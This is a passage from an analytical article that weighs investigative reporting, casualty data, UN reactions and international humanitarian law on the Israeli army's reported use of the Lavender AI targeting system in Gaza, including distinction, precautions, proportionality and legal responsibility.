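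The Times's reporting strongly supports several of Abraham's claims, because it reached the same conclusions with far more interviews. It confirmed the limit of 20, the attacks on low-ranking men in their homes and the use of what it called "a crude statistical model" that relied mainly on phone usage. It also found that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the newspaper also drew on the monitoring group's record of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Single strikes therefore often killed many people, although the record cannot show whom the army was targeting.

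The two investigations differ on when the army tightened the rules. The Times reported that from November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-level targets, which would make the limit ten. B. remembered the limit dropping to five after the first week, then rising. Perhaps it changed several times, or varied between units. The findings Reuters relays concern the rules for strikes, not Lavender, so they do not corroborate the 20-second check or the figure of 37,000.

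The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that the army also pointed to Hamas's practice of embedding itself among civilians. The acknowledgement supports Abraham's sources on the change in policy, but does not confirm the numbers they gave.

### The casualty database

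In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence records the deaths of militants. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the database listed 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, counting 7,330 deaths as certain and 1,570 as probable. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead, or 86 percent if only the certain cases count as militants.

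The journalists' sources said the database probably missed some militants, including those the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It may have missed more once the army stopped post-strike checks, since the army might not have recorded a junior operative who died in his home. The health ministry's total is probably also too low, which could mean the civilian share is higher. Herzi Halevi, the army's outgoing chief of staff, gave a much higher count of militants in January 2025, saying Israel had killed 20,000. Using his figure and the same total of 53,000 deaths, the civilian share would be lower but still 62 percent.

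The army confirmed that the database exists and, in its first reply to +972 and Local Call, did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer and called the figures "incorrect," but gave no others. It said it counted dead militants using bomb damage assessments and cross-checks with other sources, including captured documents. If Abraham's sources are right, the army did not make those assessments for many of the junior operatives it bombed.

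None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. They cover every death in 19 months of war, including those from ground fighting and from strikes unrelated to Lavender. The officers, however, described mass attacks on junior operatives mainly early in the war. The published totals also do not show how the army identified each person it killed.

The civilian share of deaths would also be a poor measure of Lavender's accuracy even if the figures covered only home strikes. A. gave the example of one marked man and ten civilians in a house. If Lavender were always right, 100 such strikes would kill 100 militants and 1,000 civilians, so 91 percent of the dead would be civilians. If it were wrong about ten of the men, the share would rise only to 92 percent. Nearly all of the civilian deaths in this example result from the decision to bomb the man at home. Experts in international law and AI warfare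 similarly told +972 Magazine that the killing in Gaza was the result of "concerted human decisions." Lavender probably had more effect by increasing the number of strikes, since officers could not have found tens of thousands of targets by hand, but the ratio of civilians to militants does not measure how many of those strikes would have happened without it.

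## The UN Secretary-General's response and the laws of war

On 5 April 2024, two days after Abraham published his report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told journalists that he was "deeply troubled" by reports that Israel was using artificial intelligence to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, he objected to leaving any part of life-and-death decisions to "the cold calculation of algorithms" and warned of "blurring accountability." He did not name Lavender, and he was responding to news reports rather than the findings of an investigation. His objection goes further than existing law, which allows armies to use software to help choose targets as long as the people who plan and approve an attack meet their legal duties.

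Guterres also discussed the Israeli attack that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers that week. He said the essential problem was not who had made the mistakes but the military procedures that "allow for those mistakes to multiply time and time again." He was not talking about AI, but the officers' account of Lavender raises the same concern, because the errors they described also followed from a procedure.

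Ten days later, five human rights experts condemned the alleged use of AI to select targets, UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* (2024) reported. They were Special Rapporteurs, unpaid specialists who are appointed by the UN Human Rights Council but are not UN staff. In their full statement on the UN website, they wrote that the revelations about Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy?, "if proven true," would help explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. They noted that more than 15,000 people had died in the first six weeks of the war, when the army seemed to rely most on AI. The timing fits their explanation, but the bombing could have been heaviest then for other reasons. The experts were firmer about the destruction of housing, which they called a crime against humanity. Neither their statement nor Guterres's remarks were a legal finding on Lavender.

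### The law that binds Israel

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules on targeting in the most detail. Israel is not a party to it, but customary international law, which binds all states, includes the same basic rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality, and applies them to wars against armed groups such as Hamas. The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt writes in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), published by West Point's Lieber Institute, that Israel accepts at least some of the Protocol's wording as custom, including its definition of a military objective.

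### Distinction

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants and to attack only military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A fighter in an armed group has no such protection between battles, so an army may attack him while he sleeps.

Lawyers disagree about who counts as a fighter. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) included only people whose continuing role is to take a direct part in hostilities. Other lawyers, including the US government's, count any member of a group's armed wing, even a cook. Under either view, links to Hamas alone do not make a man a lawful target.

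This is a problem for any attack that relies only on a score. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock describes Lavender's score as the probability of "membership in or closeness to militant groups." Her co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, says the software uses positive-unlabeled learning, in which a few people are confirmed militants and the status of the rest is unconfirmed. Human Rights Watch reached the same view of the method from Col. Yoav's lecture. A militant's brother may resemble him closely in such data, which could justify investigating the brother but not bombing him.

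In June 2026, Woodcock and Rehak published their legal analysis in a paper titled "Automating civilian harm." According to netzpolitik.org, the paper shows that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. The scoring method alone does not establish this, because analysts could use the same scores to decide whose files to open first and then examine each man properly before accepting him as a target.

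The reported definition of an operative is harder to defend. A policeman is generally a civilian, even if Hamas pays his salary, because his job is to enforce the law, not to fight. Some of Gaza's policemen may also have belonged to Hamas's military wing. The army could attack those men as fighters, but it would need evidence about each of them.

Civil defense workers, including firefighters and rescue crews, have special protection under Articles 61 to 67 in addition to their protection as civilians. They lose this special protection only if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their proper tasks and ignore a warning to stop. Under Article 65, rescue work done under military direction is not a harmful act, so working for a Hamas-run ministry certainly should not be. Even if Israel is not bound by every detail of these articles, a rescue worker who does not fight is a civilian under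 customary law.

Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that widening the category of "Hamas operative" to include such people undermines the principle of distinction. (AI-DSS stands for AI decision-support systems.) Better identification would not solve this problem because, as Andersin points out, facial recognition can establish who a man is but not whether he is a civilian.

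Article 50(1) adds that in case of doubt, an army must consider a person a civilian. Human Rights Watch argues that suspicion scores create the opposite presumption. Whether they do depends on what happens after the software marks someone. The army says an analyst must independently establish that the person is a lawful target, which would preserve the presumption of civilian status. According to the officers, the army treated everyone on the list as a target unless the person's voice was a woman's, which would reverse that presumption.

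The presumption of civilian status cannot forbid every attack where there is doubt, because soldiers are rarely certain about anyone. Schmitt describes the legal standard as "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person is a lawful target. A high Lavender score together with independent intelligence could meet that standard, but the score alone is much weaker evidence, especially if the people who trained the software counted rescue workers as operatives.

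### Precautions

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones such as time pressure and danger to troops. The law sets no maximum error rate or minimum time per target.

Schmitt makes the best case for using the systems. When an army collects so much intelligence, an analyst can overlook or misplace a crucial report. Software that gathers everything about a person reduces that risk and gives the analyst more time to assess what it finds. Schmitt suggests that failing to use such tools could sometimes violate the duty to take precautions. He finds "nothing inherently unlawful" about either Lavender or The Gospel.

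He also doubts the criticism of 20-second checks. He writes that professional armies verify targets in a series of steps, and that reviewing Lavender's output is only one of them. This answers the criticism if someone at a later step rechecks whether the man is a militant. But the later steps the officers described were finding him at home, estimating how many civilians were inside and choosing a bomb. The army says that a more senior intelligence officer and a commander must also approve, but their approval adds little verification if they rely on the same unchecked identification.

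Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses Lavender, and that the +972 accounts are "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value. His article analyzes the tool as the army describes it, a database with no predictive function. It was published six months before The Washington Post's sources said that Lavender scores people. Schmitt also writes that soldiers can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected participant who is not currently fighting demands "far greater effort." The junior suspects whom the army reportedly bombed at home were much more like the second case.

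Andersin argues that such a superficial check cannot comply with the principle of distinction "under any circumstances." That is too sweeping, since 20 seconds might be enough to confirm a man whose file another analyst had already examined. Her conclusion is much stronger if, as the officers said, nobody else had to examine the file.

A known error rate of 10 percent does not by itself establish whether an attack was lawful. Human analysts make mistakes too, and a reasonable mistake does not make an attack unlawful. But the rate is an average, and the duty to verify applies to each target. If a list of 1,000 men includes 800 with strong evidence against them, of whom 97 percent are militants, and 200 with weak evidence, of whom 62 percent are, the list as a whole is 90 percent accurate. Yet an officer who approves an attack on a man from the weaker group has a 38 percent chance of targeting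 a civilian. He can tell which group the man belongs to only by looking at the evidence, which the officers interviewed by +972 said the army did not require.

The army could probably have done more checking. Ten extra minutes for each of 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 21 hours for each of the roughly 300 soldiers who, by Dwoskin's account, staffed the army's "target factory." Ten minutes might not reveal that a phone had changed hands, but a shortage of staff cannot easily explain a 20-second check. The urgency of a single strike cannot easily explain it either, if the army sometimes waited hours after an alert to bomb the house.

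Neustein (2026) argues in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion article for Israel National News, that Israel had no time to vet targets by hand because Hamas was holding hostages, Israel faced threats on several fronts and its allies wanted a quick end to the war. Without Lavender, she writes, the army would have had to flatten whole areas. Time pressure affects what is feasible and could excuse a hurried check of a man who was about to attack. But an army that cannot verify tens of thousands of people in a few weeks can attack fewer of them. The law also requires an army to take feasible precautions even if its attack is less destructive than the alternative.

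Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News in *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that spending only 20 seconds on a target makes "meaningful, substantive human input" nearly impossible.

The duty to take precautions also covers the weapon and the time of attack. Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), planners must choose feasible means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian deaths. If the army could have attacked a man on an empty road, or used a smaller bomb, it had to consider doing so. The officers said the army bombed homes as a first option, though the army could answer that a man's home was the only realistic place to find him, which may have been true of many men.

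### Proportionality

Human Rights Watch, a strong critic of these systems, accepts that the laws of war do not prohibit attacking a valid military target who is at home. But a militant's wife and children are still civilians. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) of Additional Protocol I prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The Protocol gives no formula for this comparison, and reasonable commanders can disagree.

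The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually and that hindsight is the wrong test. It is right about hindsight because "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what a commander could reasonably foresee. If a family moved into a house unnoticed an hour before a strike, their deaths would not prove that the commander had acted unlawfully. But most of the officers' criticisms concern what the army knew, or could have found out, before it attacked. They said it relied on rough occupancy estimates and stopped checking how many people its strikes on junior operatives killed. If it did stop checking, it could not indefinitely defend its estimates by saying it didn't know the results.

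A fixed limit on civilian deaths can be lawful if it works as a ceiling. Strikes above it would need a senior commander's approval, and an officer would still have to weigh each strike below it. An army could also argue that killing any junior operative brings roughly the same military advantage, so a standing judgment of that advantage saves time and stops exhausted officers from improvising.

That argument fails if the limit replaces weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A man who fires anti-tank missiles at advancing troops is a more important military target than one who occasionally carries supplies, and the army had not tracked many junior operatives closely enough to tell which they were. With a limit of 20, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill 19 civilians as readily as one expected to kill none. An attack that kills 19 civilians for a small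 advantage can be excessive even if it is within the limit.

The limit also applies to each strike, not to each militant killed. If there is a 90 percent chance that a marked man is a militant and an 80 percent chance that he is still at home when the bomb hits, the strike has a 72 percent chance of killing a militant. If the strike is expected to kill 20 civilians whether or not he is there, the army should expect about 28 civilian deaths for every militant it kills. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, but three officers said they had seen strikes on homes where the target was absent. A commander who knows this can happen should anticipate a smaller military advantage.

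Using software to estimate civilian harm is not unlawful in itself, and a rough estimate may be better than a guess. But Andersin stresses that proportionality is a qualitative human judgment, which a statistical output cannot replace. If a program estimates that five people are in a house, someone still has to decide whether killing the target justifies killing them.

Some military experts have defended the army's general approach. *What's Legally Allowed in War* describes how the American legal scholar Geoffrey Corn and a group of retired three- and four-star generals visited the region in March 2024. Their report found that the army's efforts to reduce civilian risk reflected "a good-faith commitment" to the laws of war. The generals are well placed to judge a targeting process, but the trip's sponsor, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, promotes military cooperation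 between the US and Israel. Their general finding of good faith also cannot show how officers treated junior suspects in October 2023.

### The combined effect of many strikes

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972 Magazine, 2026), Ben Daniel objects to judging strikes one at a time. He argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions, and that once an army produces targets by the thousand, examining each attack reveals almost nothing about the overall result.

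According to the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu two days into the war that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu replied. "Bring down buildings." By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in 2014.

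Ben Daniel is right that the proportionality rule has no cumulative limit. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians and each important enough to justify those deaths, it could kill 5,000 civilians without violating the rule. A faster supply of targets would therefore allow many more civilian deaths even if every decision were lawful.

But he underestimates what examining individual strikes could reveal. The officers' main complaint was that nobody properly examined the targets. If independent investigators reviewed a random sample of 200 strikes, including the evidence against each man and the expected civilian deaths, they could estimate how often the army broke the rules. Many strikes might fail the ordinary standard, in which case a new one would be unnecessary.

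The law also applies beyond single attacks. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to act when they learn of violations. A policy of bombing people without adequate verification can itself be unlawful. Ben Daniel also calls the war a genocide, a conclusion that a UN commission has reached and Israel rejects. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and an error rate or a casualty limit cannot prove that intent by itself.

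His claim that AI made killing on this scale possible is plausible, since the officers said they could not have found so many human targets by hand. However, Netanyahu's reported reply suggests that political pressure for mass bombing existed without the software. Neustein likewise thinks the alternative to Lavender was indiscriminate destruction, though she uses this to defend the system.

### Responsibility for an unlawful strike

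Human Rights Watch does not consider Lavender an autonomous weapon, because a person separately decides whether to attack and carries out the attack. The organization says that acting on Lavender's recommendations without sufficient scrutiny, and harming civilians as a result, would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes. A state can violate the duty to take precautions even if no individual had the state of mind that a war crime requires.

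Under customary law, Israel would be responsible for its army's violations, and Article 91 of the Protocol sets out the same rule. Schmitt notes that this remains true when soldiers exceed their orders. A claim against the state would therefore not depend on identifying which officer, or which line of code, caused the mistake.

Individual guilt is harder to establish. The gravest violations listed in Article 85(3) include willfully attacking civilians and launching an indiscriminate attack while knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who honestly believed a marked man was a militant did not intend to kill a civilian. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "willfully" includes recklessness, so a prosecutor might argue that the officer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The officer could reply that his superiors had told him the list was 90 percent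 accurate and had ordered him to accept it. Orders do not excuse a manifestly unlawful act, but a court might not consider approving one name manifestly unlawful.

The commander who approved the strike had his own duty under Article 57, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack." He could reasonably rely on his intelligence staff unless he had reason to believe they had stopped checking. His defense would be stronger if the reports he received concealed how the staff had identified the man.

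If the officers' account is accurate, the people who set the policy face the greatest legal risk. They knew the sample's error rate, approved the wholesale use of the lists and decided how much checking to require. Those who set the civilian casualty limits would also have to answer for strikes that the limits encouraged. Under Article 86(2), superiors can be responsible for their subordinates' violations if they had information that should have alerted them and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or stop the violations.

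Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) relays warnings from Human Rights Watch and the ICRC that automation may leave gaps in responsibility. These gaps arise mainly because responsibility is hard to prove. The engineer may not know how officers use the scores, the officer may not know how the engineer defined an operative, and the commander may know neither. An army can reduce this problem by recording who set the threshold, what evidence the analyst saw and why the commander approved the strike, and choosing not to keep these records is also a human decision.
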